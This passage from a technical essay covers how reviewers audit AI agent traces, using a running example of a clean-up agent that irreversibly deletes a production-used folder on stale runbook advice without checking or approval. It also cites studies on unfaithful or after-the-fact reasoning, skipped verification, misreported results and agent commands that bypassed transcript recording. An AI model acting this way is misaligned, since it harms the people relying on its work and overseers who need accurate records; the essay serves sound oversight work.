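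An agent may receive a correct tool result and still ignore it or report something else. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of tools called ToolUniverse, points out that a successful call doesn't establish that the agent used the result faithfully.

When an error does appear, it may come long after the mistake. Zhao and colleagues looked for the decisive error in each failed run, the one that determined the failure. Half of the runs had made theirs by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried at step 2 to move into the folder that held a code repository. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. The agent took the lack of output for success and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came 21 steps after the mistake, at step 23, when the agent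 tried to save the work to the repository.

Visible errors are also a poor predictor of whether a run will succeed. Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one error signal before it was too late to recover in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. A red badge can help a reviewer find an error, but they have to look at what the agent did next to learn whether it responded sensibly.

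### The check that has no bar

The clean-up agent never called `check_mounts`, so the tree has no row for it. The waterfall has no gap either, because the deletion began as soon as the model call ended.

Adaline suggests using the tree to check whether the model called the expected tool. The tree lists the tools the agent called, but the reviewer has to know which one to expect.

Missing checks are common enough to matter. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), insufficient verification made up 28% of the failure signals from agents on software-engineering tasks. Grok 4 did worst, ending 86% of its runs with unverified code changes. Zhao and colleagues attribute only 3.7% of decisive errors to acting before a basic check, but they attribute another 30.7% to relying on an unverified assumption, and a check might have prevented some of those too.

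Reviewers can see a missing step once they have something to compare the run with. Anyone who expects a test after every code change can see Grok 4's habit in the tree, because the last tool call is an edit rather than a test. Reviewers can also compare a run with others by the same agent. If 950 out of 1,000 clean-up runs called `check_mounts` before deleting anything, a simple query would find the other 50. They would be hard to notice in a merged flame graph, because its `check_mounts` box would be only about 5% narrower than if every run had made the check.

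*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with programs built on LangGraph, an agent framework. In 3 of the paper's 19 test scenarios, several things went wrong together and the program failed silently. The only way to detect this was to compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

### A parent is the caller, not the reason

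Parent ids do record one kind of cause. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs agents on standard tests and records their spans. They argue that these traces capture "both the sequence of actions and their causal organization", because each span points to the operation that started it. They are right about calls. If a sub-agent had deleted the folder, a reviewer could follow the parent ids from the deletion to the sub-agent and then to the agent that had delegated the work. The reviewer would need that chain to establish which agent acted.

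Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, object that OpenTelemetry's spans don't capture where an agent's reasoning came from or how fresh its memory was. They give a brief example, without a trace, of an outdated memory record at step 3 that leads to a failure at step 18. In a trace viewer, the two steps could be siblings with 14 rows between them, and step 3 would look like an ordinary successful look-up.

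The clean-up run has the same problem over a shorter distance. The old runbook page led the agent to delete the folder, but no pointer connects the search (span 5) with the deletion (span 7). The influence travelled like this:

1. The agent's software ran the search. The agent's own span was active at the time, so it became the parent of span 5.
2. The software added the text of the page to the conversation.
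3. It sent the conversation to the model, which read the page and wrote a request to delete `/mnt/backup-old`. This call was span 6, and its parent was again the agent's span.
4. The software carried out the deletion as span 7, with the same parent.

The page affected the deletion because its text was in the model's context window, which is the text the model can read when it writes a reply. The parent ids came from the trace context, which would have been the same whatever the page said.

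A single parent pointer couldn't represent this kind of influence anyway, because a model's choice may depend on many things it has read. When an agent chooses its *k*th tool call, up to *k* − 1 earlier tool results may affect the choice. Over *n* tool calls, the number of possible influences is

0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

A run with 200 tool calls has 19,900 possible influences of this kind, but the tree has only 200 parent pointers for those calls.

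Ordinary programs can have a version of this problem. In *Critical path tracing shows the wrong critical path for async script* (2024), a user reported that Jaeger had marked the wrong critical path for a Python script. Someone replied that the script's three operations were siblings in the trace, although one arguably couldn't succeed without another, and that there was no "right" way to work out the path among equal siblings.

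Arrows in a graph view can give a false impression of influence. OpenSearch draws its arrows from parent to child, so the clean-up run would have seven arrows from the agent to its steps and none from the search to the deletion. Langfuse can infer its graph from the timing and nesting of the steps. If it drew arrows from the search to the next model call and on to the deletion, they would happen to follow the route the page took, but the same arrows would appear if the model had ignored the page and picked the folder from the list of volumes.

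The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also say that a tool's result may influence the agent's next decision. Their spans record the result and the later action separately, and the parent ids don't show whether the result led to the action.

### Could links or attributes fill the gap?

Span links could fill part of this gap. The agent's software receives each tool request in a model reply, so it could reliably link the deletion to span 6, the reply that requested it. It also sends the tool results to the model, so it could link span 6 to the list of volumes and the runbook search. A reviewer could then trace the deletion back to the search without relying on the order of the rows.

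These links would show which earlier results were in the model's context, but not which ones it used. In a long run whose history the software never shortens, every model call would link to every earlier result. Nearly 20,000 links would do little to help a reviewer find the result that affected a particular call.

Attributes could record facts about the sources. If the search span included the date of the runbook page, a viewer could flag any deletion that followed a search returning a page more than a year old. This would answer Steinder and Franke's complaint about freshness, at least for sources that have dates. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record the evidence behind an agent's actions, also draws on W3C PROV, a standard for describing where data came from. Unlike a parent id, PROV can distinguish using a source from deriving something from it, and can record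 that a source has become invalid.

Recording why an agent made a choice is harder. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagine two runs in which an agent investigating a database fault checks the same component. In one run it is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other it has noticed a clue in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so the spans would not show the difference. Vispute and Kadam want the agent to record its intention, what it concluded from each result and how that conclusion changed its plan. Developers could already put such notes in span attributes, but each team would do it differently, which would make runs hard to compare.

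An agent's explanation may also be wrong. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may invent a coherent story after the fact, so they use separate programs to log its tool calls, commands and file changes. Comparing these logs with the agent's notes would reveal if it claimed to have searched the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn, but it can't confirm the agent's reason for choosing a region. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's confession. According to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent later confessed that it had guessed and skipped verification. A complete trace with no checking step would be better evidence of the missing check than the confession.

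*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) argues that a span can hold almost any fact but is limited by the lack of independent observation. A span may record that an agent issued a command even if the command never ran. The system therefore also collects records from the operating system. It connects a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and labels the connection as inferred. In tests on three workloads, the cross-platform version increased running time by a median of 62% to 409%.

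*AgentLoupe* (2026) proposes a more direct connection, in which software labels each operating system action with an identifier for the model exchange that produced it. The label stays with the files and network connections the agent touches. In the clean-up run, the label could tie the deletion to span 6 even if another program had carried it out. It wouldn't identify which part of the model's input led to the choice of `/mnt/backup-old`, so a reviewer would still have to read that input.

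## Judging one decision from its spans

To judge whether the clean-up agent's deletion was sound, a reviewer has to trace it back to the model call that led to it and establish what was in the agent's context at that point. The reviewer considers the damage to production last, because the agent had no information about it when it chose the folder.

1. List the actions that changed something. Go by the tools' names and arguments and ignore the length of the bars. In the clean-up run, `list_volumes` and `search_runbook` only read information, so the deletion is the one action to judge.
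2. Find the model call that chose the action. For the deletion, this is span 6.
3. Rebuild what the model had in front of it in that call, including its instructions, the user's request and the earlier tool results.
4. List the tools it could have used, including those it never called.
5. Read the reason it gave, if the trace contains one.
6. Check the action against the agent's instructions and its permissions, which may differ. The software let the agent delete any folder, but the engineer had ruled out anything that production uses.
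7. Write down a verdict, and only then look at the result.

### Finding the action and the choice behind it

A tool's name isn't always enough to identify the actions that matter. Many agents have a general tool that runs any shell command, and only the arguments show whether a call read a file or erased one.

Some actions have no tool span because the model's provider ran the tool on its own servers. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* includes a request in which OpenAI runs Python code for the model. The code and its output appear inside the model's reply, so a filter for tool spans would miss them. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline* describes a "Show Failures Only" mode. An error filter like this would find nothing in the clean-up run.

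A reviewer should use the tool call's id, where possible, to match an action to the model call that requested it. This identifies the right call even if several overlap. In an OpenTelemetry example where an agent looks up the weather in Paris, the same id appears in the model's reply, on the `get_weather` span, and beside the result in the next model call's input.

The trace contains the copy of the id in the model's reply only if content capture was on. Otherwise, the reviewer has to assume that the request came from the last model call under the same agent that finished before the tool started. That assumption is safe in the clean-up run because no steps overlap.

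The model may have made the important choice earlier. If it wrote in span 4 that it would delete whatever the runbook listed, for example, then it settled on a rule before reading the page, and span 6 only applied that rule. A reviewer who has the text should search backwards for the first reply that mentions the folder or commits to a way of choosing one.

### Rebuilding what the agent knew

The best evidence of what the agent knew is the input to the model call that chose the action, but the agent's instructions may be in a separate attribute. In another of OpenTelemetry's examples, a user asks for a joke and the model refuses because `gen_ai.system_instructions` contains "You must never tell jokes". The message history contains only the request and a line telling the model that it is a helpful bot, so the refusal would look like a mistake to someone who read only the history.

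A trace may list a document without its date, because OpenTelemetry doesn't require one. Before holding the runbook page's age against the agent, a reviewer has to establish that the page was 14 months old and that the agent could have known this from the text it received. The reviewer shouldn't fault the agent if the date was only in the company's document system.

Finding out which tools the agent had may be easier. OpenTelemetry used to advise against recording tool definitions by default, but its later attribute list advises only against recording their optional parts. One sample span lists each tool's name and type even with content capture off. A name alone may not be enough, because skipping `check_mounts` is easier to excuse if the tool's description never explained what it checked.

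This table shows where to look for each answer:

| Question | Attribute | Recorded by default? | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the agent asked to do? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` and the user's messages in `gen_ai.input.messages` | No | Look up the instructions for that version of the agent, and find the request in the chat or ticket system |
| What did it know? | `gen_ai.input.messages` on the model call that chose the action; `gen_ai.tool.call.result` on earlier tool calls | No | Retrieve each source as it stood that day; a new search may return a corrected page |
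| What could it do? | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Sometimes names and types; not full descriptions | Check that day's configuration, or look for the tool in other runs of the same version |
| Why did it act? | Reasoning and text in `gen_ai.output.messages` | No | Leave the reason open; an explanation the agent gives later is new text |
| What exactly did it do? | `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Name yes, arguments no | Check the logs of the system it acted on |
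| Who approved it? | None | No | Check the agent software's permission events, messages and access logs |

### Who approved the deletion

OpenTelemetry's conventions appear to have no field for human approval. In late November 2026, the attribute list on its website had no field for an approval, a permission or the person who granted either. That list dates from before the conventions moved to their own repository, but Wang's August summary of the new repository doesn't mention an approval field either.

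TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor, who needs to know who authorised the agent and within what limits. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A compliance team looking for evidence of that oversight would find no standard event for it and nothing connecting an approval to the action it covered.

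That connection matters because an engineer who clicks "approve" on a message reading "Delete old backups?" hasn't necessarily agreed to delete `/mnt/backup-old`. A useful record would contain the approver, the time and the exact arguments the approver saw. Some agent software records part of this outside the conventions, as Claude Code does with its `tool_decision` event. Wang describes approval events in TrueFoundry's own agent software. A team could also put an approval number in a custom attribute on the tool span.

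In the clean-up run, nobody had time to read and approve this particular call, because the deletion started as soon as the model's reply ended, at 76 seconds, and took 0.04 seconds. Somebody may still have given the agent standing permission to delete folders.

### A verdict from names and times

A reviewer who has only the names, times and statuses of the eight spans, and none of the text, can tell that the agent deleted something without checking mounts or waiting for approval, but not what the engineer had asked for.

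The same eight spans could come from two different situations. In one, the engineer asks the agent to free space without touching anything production uses, and the agent deletes a folder without checking whether production uses it. In the other, the engineer writes, "I have confirmed that nothing uses `/mnt/backup-old`. Delete it unless the runbook says not to." The agent finds nothing in the runbook against deleting the folder, so it deletes it. The agent's decision was sound in this second case, even if the engineer was mistaken and production loses the same folder.

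The verdict is therefore "cannot be determined". A list of available tools wouldn't change this, because the agent might have had `check_mounts` and a good reason not to use it. The damage is equally compatible with a sound decision and an unsound one, so knowing about it doesn't justify a reviewer in writing "probably unsound".

### A verdict from the full text

Now suppose the company had recorded the text. Span 6 and the spans before it contain the following (the details are invented):

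| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Engineer's request | Free 50 GB on the staging server without deleting anything that production uses |
| Tool definitions | `list_volumes`, `search_runbook`, `delete_path`, and `check_mounts`, which "lists every system that currently has a folder mounted" |
| Result of `list_volumes` | `/mnt/backup-old` takes up 61 GB |
| Result of `search_runbook` | A page, dated 14 months earlier, that lists `/mnt/backup-old` as safe to delete |
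| Model's reasoning | The runbook lists the folder as safe, and deleting it frees enough space |
| Model's request | `delete_path` with the path `/mnt/backup-old` |

The decision was unsound. The engineer had allowed the deletion only if production was not using the folder. The agent's only evidence was a page that had been accurate, at best, 14 months earlier, and the page's date was in the text the agent read. The agent had a tool that could check directly whether production was using the folder, but didn't use it before a deletion that might be irreversible.

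The agent's best defence is that it followed the company's own runbook, which is usually the right thing for an employee to do. This defence would be stronger if the page were only a week old or if the agent had no way to check. But even without `check_mounts`, it could have asked the engineer. The runbook was a good reason to consider deleting the folder, but it couldn't establish whether production was using the folder that day.

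Production was using the folder, but the verdict would be the same if nobody had touched it for a year.

### The same damage after a sound decision

Suppose the only change is that the agent, after reading the runbook, calls `check_mounts` on `/mnt/backup-old`, and the tool returns an empty list. The agent deletes the folder, and production loses it as before. The result was wrong because the tool's list of mounts had stopped updating the previous night, and neither the tool's description nor its result showed this.

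This decision was sound. The agent asked the right question, used the tool meant to answer it, and acted on a clear answer. The old page matters much less because the agent had what looked like current evidence. If the result had shown when the list was last updated, the verdict would depend on whether the agent should have noticed it was out of date.

Four versions of the run show how the verdict and the damage can come apart:

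| Did the agent check? | What did the tool return? | Was production using the folder? | Damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing, because the agent never called it | Yes | Folder lost | Unsound |
| No | Nothing, because the agent never called it | No | None | Unsound |
| Yes | No system is using the folder (wrong) | Yes | Folder lost | Sound |
| Yes | Production is using the folder (correct) | Yes | Folder lost | Unsound |

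The difference affects what the company should fix. After the original run, it might change the agent's instructions or make the software refuse any deletion without a recent check. After the run with the wrong answer, it should repair `check_mounts`, because telling the agent to be more careful would achieve little.

In both runs where the agent checked, the trace contains a successful `check_mounts` call followed by a deletion. In one run, the agent relied on a faulty tool, and in the other, it ignored a correct warning. A reviewer can't tell the two apart from span names and times, and has to read the tool's result.

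Honeycomb says that the model "is rarely the root cause" when an agent fails. That fits the run with the faulty tool but not the original clean-up run, where every tool worked as designed.

### Keeping hindsight out of the verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A reviewer who knows that production lost its data may feel that the word "backup" in the folder's name should have worried the agent. If nobody had been using the folder, the same word might have seemed like a good reason to delete it.

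Reviewing only the runs that caused damage can hide most of an agent's unsound decisions. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 clean-ups without checking whether production is using the folder, and production is using it in 5% of them. All 1,000 decisions are unsound, but only 50 cause harm. A company that investigates only complaints will see those 50 and may conclude that the agent chooses well 95% of the time.

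Suppose the company then requires the agent to run `check_mounts`, which misses 2% of the folders in use. If the agent deletes only the folders that the tool reports as unused, it will wrongly delete 50 × 0.02 = 1 folder. That run will produce a complaint, but the decision the reviewer examines will be sound.

As one precaution, a colleague can hide the outcome by giving the reviewer the trace only up to the end of span 6, without mentioning what happened to the folder. If the reviewer already knows about the outage, they can instead ask whether their verdict would be the same if the folder had been unused. If it wouldn't be, the outcome is influencing the verdict.

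The reviewer can also check where each fact in the verdict came from. Some facts, such as the page's date, were in the messages the agent read. Others, such as whether production was using the folder in the original run, weren't in the messages, but the agent could have found them with a tool it had. Missing a fact of this second kind counts against the agent if a reasonable agent would have looked. The agent couldn't have learned of the fault in `check_mounts` either way, so it shouldn't count against the agent.

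The result is still useful after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. It can reveal a faulty tool or an outdated page, and it lets the reviewer check whether the agent reported its work accurately. In OpenTelemetry's code example, for instance, the tool's output is "(10, 20)", but the model's reply to the user gives the random number as 89 and its square as 7,921. This is probably careless sample data, but in a real run the decision to run the code could be sound and the report still wrong, so the reviewer should judge the two separately.

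### How far to trust the stated reason

According to the reasoning in span 6, the agent deleted the folder because the runbook listed it as safe. This reasoning is evidence of why the agent acted, but not proof, because a model can leave out something that influenced its choice or write a plausible justification for a choice that had another cause.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested for omissions in models' reasoning. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, including a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue to the user's leanings. The clue had the same wording whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted how many of the answers that followed the user's leanings came with reasoning that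 stated an intention to tailor the answer.

All 15 models admitted this less often when the clue came from a tool. The gap in the admission rate ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed no model's gap by more than 7 points on the study's main measure, the share of all answers that follow the clue without admitting it:

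unadmitted share = share that follow the clue × (1 − admission rate)

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the clue, whether it is in the user's message or comes from a tool. If the model admits following the clue in 80% of those cases when it is in the user's message, it follows the clue without admitting it in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all answers. If it admits this in only 30% of those cases when the clue comes from a tool, the figure is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

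These rates depend on another model's reading of the reasoning. A second judging model found more admissions but the same overall pattern. The clues were also about opinions, so the gap could differ for a runbook page. Still, the page in the clean-up run reached the agent as a tool result. If the reasoning in span 6 hadn't mentioned the page, the reviewer couldn't have concluded that it had no effect on the decision.

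Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a choice closer to the one in the clean-up run, which was whether to call a tool at all. For two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, they trained a simple classifier to predict this choice from the model's internal activity just before it began to write its reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the classifier picked out the tool-call case over 90% of the time on both models and both tests.

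Being able to predict the decision doesn't by itself show that the reasoning had no effect on it, since a person could often make the same prediction from the user's request. The researchers therefore changed the model's internal activity directly. They calculated the average difference in activity between cases with and without a tool call, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model worked. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. Adding an unrelated difference of similar size reversed none.

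In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards calling a tool, it set the volume to 100 and concluded in its reasoning that this was "the correct action". This reads like an explanation of the choice, but the researchers had caused it. The experiment shows that a model can justify a choice that its reasoning didn't cause, but not how often this happens in ordinary runs, which have no such interference.

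Other experiments show that reasoning can drive an action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents moved files, some of which were locked. The researchers wrote two versions of each history, one with a particular file locked and one with it unlocked, and had the model reason about each. In one set of cases, a model using its own reasoning for each version moved the file 4 times when it was locked and 37 times when it was unlocked. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between versions, the model moved the file 39 times when it was locked and 4 times when it was unlocked. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues similarly found that agents in simple grid worlds acted on reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

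*Computation, Not Memory* reports that in a related test of the same agents, editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair of histories. The reasoning as a whole could therefore control the move even when the sentence that seemed to explain it did not. A reviewer can't assume that a single line from span 6, such as the one about the runbook, caused the decision.

If the cause matters, the reviewer can test it by sending the full input from span 6 to the same version of the model 20 times, without carrying out any of the tool requests, and then 20 more times with the runbook's line about `/mnt/backup-old` removed. If the model chooses the folder 18 times with the line and twice without it, the line probably drove the choice. If it chooses the folder 18 times in both cases, the stated reason is probably wrong or at least incomplete.

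A reviewer can judge the clean-up run without this test, because the verdict depends on what the agent had read and could have checked. The stated reason is most useful for finding claims the reviewer can check, such as the claim that the runbook listed the folder as safe.

### Recording the verdict on the span

A reviewer can store the verdict with the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event for this. The event's parent should be the span being evaluated. For the clean-up run, that should be span 6, where the model chose the folder, not the deletion span, because the deletion worked as requested.

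| Attribute | Requirement | Value for the original run |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.evaluation.name` | Always | `decision_soundness` |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | If applicable | `unsound` |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | If applicable | None |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | Recommended | Relied on a 14-month-old page and skipped `check_mounts`, although the request ruled out folders that production uses |
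| `gen_ai.response.id` | Recommended when available | The id of the model's reply in span 6 |

The response id lets software connect the verdict to the right model call even if the span's id is no longer available, which may help when the review happens weeks later. OpenTelemetry recommends a small, documented set of labels, and `sound`, `unsound` and `undetermined` should be enough here. The numerical score is best left out. If a team counted `undetermined` as 0.5, an agent whose decisions nobody could judge would have the same average as one that was right half the time.

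As Wang points out, the event only records a verdict made elsewhere. The verdict may come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the event has no standard field to show which, so a reader could easily mistake an automatic score for an engineer's judgment. The team should add custom attributes for the reviewer's identity, whether the reviewer had the full text, and whether they knew the outcome.

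Once the verdicts are stored, the team can search for unsound deletions by agent version or compare them across models. Counting the undetermined verdicts is also useful. If 40 out of 50 reviews are undetermined because the tool arguments are missing, the team knows which recording setting to change.

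## Views that put the text of the run first

To judge the clean-up agent's deletion, a reviewer had to open several spans, pick out the messages and tool results, and put them in order. Some viewers do this automatically and give the text of the run more prominence than the times.

### The transcript view

Laminar, which makes an open-source trace viewer, argues for this approach most directly. Its *Agent traces aren't backend traces. Stop reading them like they are* (2026) describes an agent run as "a conversation with side effects". Someone debugging an agent usually wants to know why it called a particular tool when it did, and according to Laminar, the answer is in what the model wrote just before the call. A span tree keeps that text in an attribute of the model call, so the reader has to click through one span after another and soon loses their place. Laminar's transcript view puts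 the reasoning directly above the tool call.

The transcript comes from the same spans as the tree. Laminar describes how its software converts them:

1. It finds the task by searching the system and user messages for the prompt the agent received, even if that prompt is many messages deep.
2. It leaves out spans that exist only to hold other spans.
3. It lists the model's turns and the tool calls from top to bottom.
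4. It folds everything a sub-agent did into one card, which shows the sub-agent's name, duration, cost, instructions and the start of its final message. Clicking the card opens the steps inside.
5. It adds a one-line preview to each row, taken from the start of the model's reply or from the first argument or result of a tool call.

If the company had recorded the text of the clean-up run, a text-first view would begin with the engineer's request. The row for the deletion would show `/mnt/backup-old`, and the row above it would show the start of the model's reply about the runbook. The deletion, which was less than half a pixel wide in the waterfall, would be as easy to see as any other step.

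Laminar kept two older views. The first, a strip of coloured bars above the transcript, works like a small waterfall. In Laminar's main example, the strip shows three sub-agents investigating a failing checkout page at the same time, and a fourth writing an update for the company after they finish. The second, the tree, is still available from a menu, mainly for checking whether spans are under the right parent.

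The previews and cards save time, but they can hide what a reviewer needs. If the deletion tool took a setting such as `recursive` before the path, the preview might show only "true". Laminar suggests scanning the cards and opening "the one that looks wrong", but the card for a sub-agent that returns a false sales figure can look normal.

### Text logs in user tests

Laminar is promoting its own product and reports no user test. Two studies from 2026 compared text logs with drawings of a run, and the logs did worse in both.

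In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow of icons with failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why. They used VibeTrace for five questions and the ordinary text log of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, for the other five. On average, they answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, a difference of about one question in five. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the log.

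*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 14 researchers reviewed long runs by a research agent. Each participant reviewed one run in a chat log with a document viewer beside it, and another in the Atlas tool, which adds a branching diagram of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. The chat log also contained the rejected directions, but participants often couldn't find them. The median rating for making decisions transparent was 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the chat log. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to "legibility" rather than to the amount of information. The ratings don't measure whether participants understood the decisions correctly.

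Both teams were testing their own tools, and neither log had Laminar's cards, previews or time strip, so the results don't refute Laminar's argument. They do suggest that printing the text in order isn't enough for a long run. VibeTrace also shares a weakness with the waterfall, because it sizes each icon by how long the step took. The 0.04-second deletion would get one of the smallest icons, and it wouldn't be red.

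In a second study by Yan and colleagues, eight experienced users worked with the drawing and the dialogue side by side. Six spent most of their time on the drawing, and the other two spent most of theirs on the dialogue. The users typically started in the dialogue, used an overview to find the relevant part of the run, and then inspected the details in the drawing.

*TraceView* (2026) presents a graph that labels the steps of a program-repair agent as thoughts, actions and results. In a survey, five researchers found it useful for scanning a run but wanted a more readable graph and easier navigation.

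### Honeycomb's Agent Timeline

Honeycomb keeps time as the main axis but starts from a conversation, which may include several traces. *Agent Timeline* (2026), which announced this view, describes a hypothetical engineer called late at night because an agent stopped while a customer was trying to get a refund. One tool shows only successful model calls, and another shows an error from the payments service that may be unrelated. Agent Timeline shows that the agent called a rate-limited payments service six times before giving up. In this example the investigation takes five minutes instead of forty, but those times are illustrative, not measured.

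According to Honeycomb's reference page, *Agent Timeline*, the view groups spans by agent, and within each agent by type: agent invocations, model calls and tool calls. Selecting a span opens a panel with its messages, "if available", or a tool's arguments and result. The traces underneath show what happened in the services the agent called.

This suits problems that cross from the agent into ordinary software, such as the warehouse database that timed out and made a refused refund look like the agent's fault. It works less well for following an agent's reasoning, because the reader still has to select each span to see its text. Honeycomb points out that the timeline still shows the structure of the conversation even if a company sends no text. That helps with privacy, but the timeline can then look complete even though it lacks the text a reader needs to judge a decision.

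### A viewer that starts from messages

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes Inspect, software for running such tests. Inspect's viewer has a tab for the messages in each test case and separate tabs for scores and other data. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* calls reading the message history "critically important" for understanding how well a test is constructed. The history is also useful for judging the agent.

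Inspect stores each run as a series of events and uses spans only to group them. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the event for a model call records the full list of input messages, the tools the model could use, and its output. The event for a tool call records the arguments, the result, and the size before and after any truncation. In a log of the clean-up run, a reviewer could open the model call that chose the folder and find the runbook page and the description of `check_mounts`.

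Inspect also has an approval event, which OpenTelemetry's conventions appear to lack. The event records the proposed tool call, what the approver was shown, the approver's name, the decision and any explanation.

Storing all this text can take less space than the earlier calculation of repeated histories suggests, because Inspect can store a repeated message once instead of copying it into every model call. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, this and better compression made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, and the savings are larger for longer runs.

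A log built from messages can still be wrong. UK AISI's *Changelog* for October 2026 includes a fix for logged model inputs that changed when an agent later edited a message. A reviewer reading a log made before the fix might see the edited version and assume the model had read it. Another fix that month stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording.

The text on screen may also differ from the text in the log. Inspect normally displays a model's output with formatting, but a setting described in UK AISI's *Task Views* shows the log's content literally and makes invisible characters visible. This is useful if an agent has read a web page containing characters a person wouldn't notice.

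The main drawback is that the agent has to run in Inspect or connect to it, which is practical for tests but less so for a company's live systems. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a companion tool for analysing transcripts, can import runs from LangSmith, Arize Phoenix, MLflow and other tracing products, but anything those products didn't record will also be missing from the imported runs.

### Gaps in transcripts made from spans

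A transcript made from spans is blank wherever the agent didn't send the text. According to Redpanda's *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference*, Redpanda builds the transcript for agents that customers run themselves entirely from the spans the agent exports. If the agent exports none, its transcript page stays empty, although Redpanda can still count the tokens of model calls that pass through its gateway.

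Partial gaps are easier to misread. Redpanda lists what is missing with several agent frameworks, including versions of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The last column applies each gap to the clean-up run:

| Framework | What the transcript lacks | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| ADK Go | Text of prompts and replies | A deletion with no request or reasoning around it |
| ADK Java | Model calls, token counts and message text | A search followed by a deletion, with no model call between them |
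| ADK Python | Tool arguments and results | A deletion with no folder name |
| CrewAI | Separate rows for tool calls | No row for the deletion, only the model call that requested it |

Some of this text may still be in the spans. ADK Python, for example, records tool arguments under its own attribute names, which Redpanda's transcript software doesn't read. A reviewer who finds a blank in the transcript should open the original span before concluding the text is lost.

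The software may also have to guess where a step belongs. Redpanda assigns a tool call to a turn by following the call's parent ids up to an `invoke_agent` span. If it finds none, it uses the turn whose time window covers the call, which could be the wrong turn if two overlap.

Even a complete transcript can separate a choice from its reasons. According to Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did*, the detailed view combines the text from all the model calls in a turn and lists the tool calls in a side panel. The clean-up run has only one turn, so the sentence about the runbook would be in the combined text and the deletion in the side panel. Unlike in Laminar's view, the reader couldn't tell from the layout that one came just before the other.

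Redpanda handles missing data well. If a tool's result or arguments are missing, the viewer labels them as not recorded instead of leaving a blank that could be mistaken for an empty result. For agents that report compaction, it also marks where the agent shortened its history and how many messages it dropped.

### Giving reasoning its own stream

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes changing what is recorded as well as how it is displayed. Its software would add a "cognitive" stream for the agent's reasoning to two streams that resemble ordinary tracing, with all three sharing the same trace identifiers.

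| Stream | What it stores | How the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Calls to the agent's own functions, with their status, duration and summaries of arguments and results | It wraps the functions while the program runs |
| Cognitive | Prompts, replies, and any reasoning, plans and reflections found in them | It intercepts model calls and searches the replies for markers, tags or named fields |
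| Contextual | Web requests, database queries and other contact with outside systems | It mostly uses OpenTelemetry's automatic recording of common libraries |

In the clean-up run, the cognitive stream would contain the sentence about the runbook if the model had written it in a marked section of its reply. Without such a section, AgentTrace would pass the reply on unchanged and record no separate reasoning.

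When AgentTrace finds marked reasoning in a reply, it removes the reasoning before returning the reply to the agent's program. If that program normally keeps the reasoning in the conversation, the next model call will have a different history than it would without tracing, so the recording could change the agent's behaviour.

The paper describes the software but reports no experiment. It says the overhead is low without giving a measurement, and it doesn't compare reviewers who had the cognitive stream with those who didn't.

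Like any other record of an agent's reasoning, the stream may not show what caused an action, and it lacks anything the model's provider withholds. Labeling the kind of reasoning it contains would help. In April 2026, Meridian Labs changed how Inspect Scout prepares messages for automatic checks, so that it distinguishes full thinking, a summary of it, and thinking that the provider has removed.

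OpenTelemetry's messages already have a place for reasoning, so the main benefit of a separate stream is probably that it's easier to search. A team could search thousands of runs for plans that mention deleting something, then read the model calls around each plan.

Atlas records the directions an agent considered and rejected, with a reason for each rejection. AgentTrace doesn't clearly separate out these rejected directions. The record is useful for a research agent, whose user may want to return to an abandoned idea. But the reasons are the agent's own account, and an option the agent never thought of has no branch.

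### Asking a model about the trace

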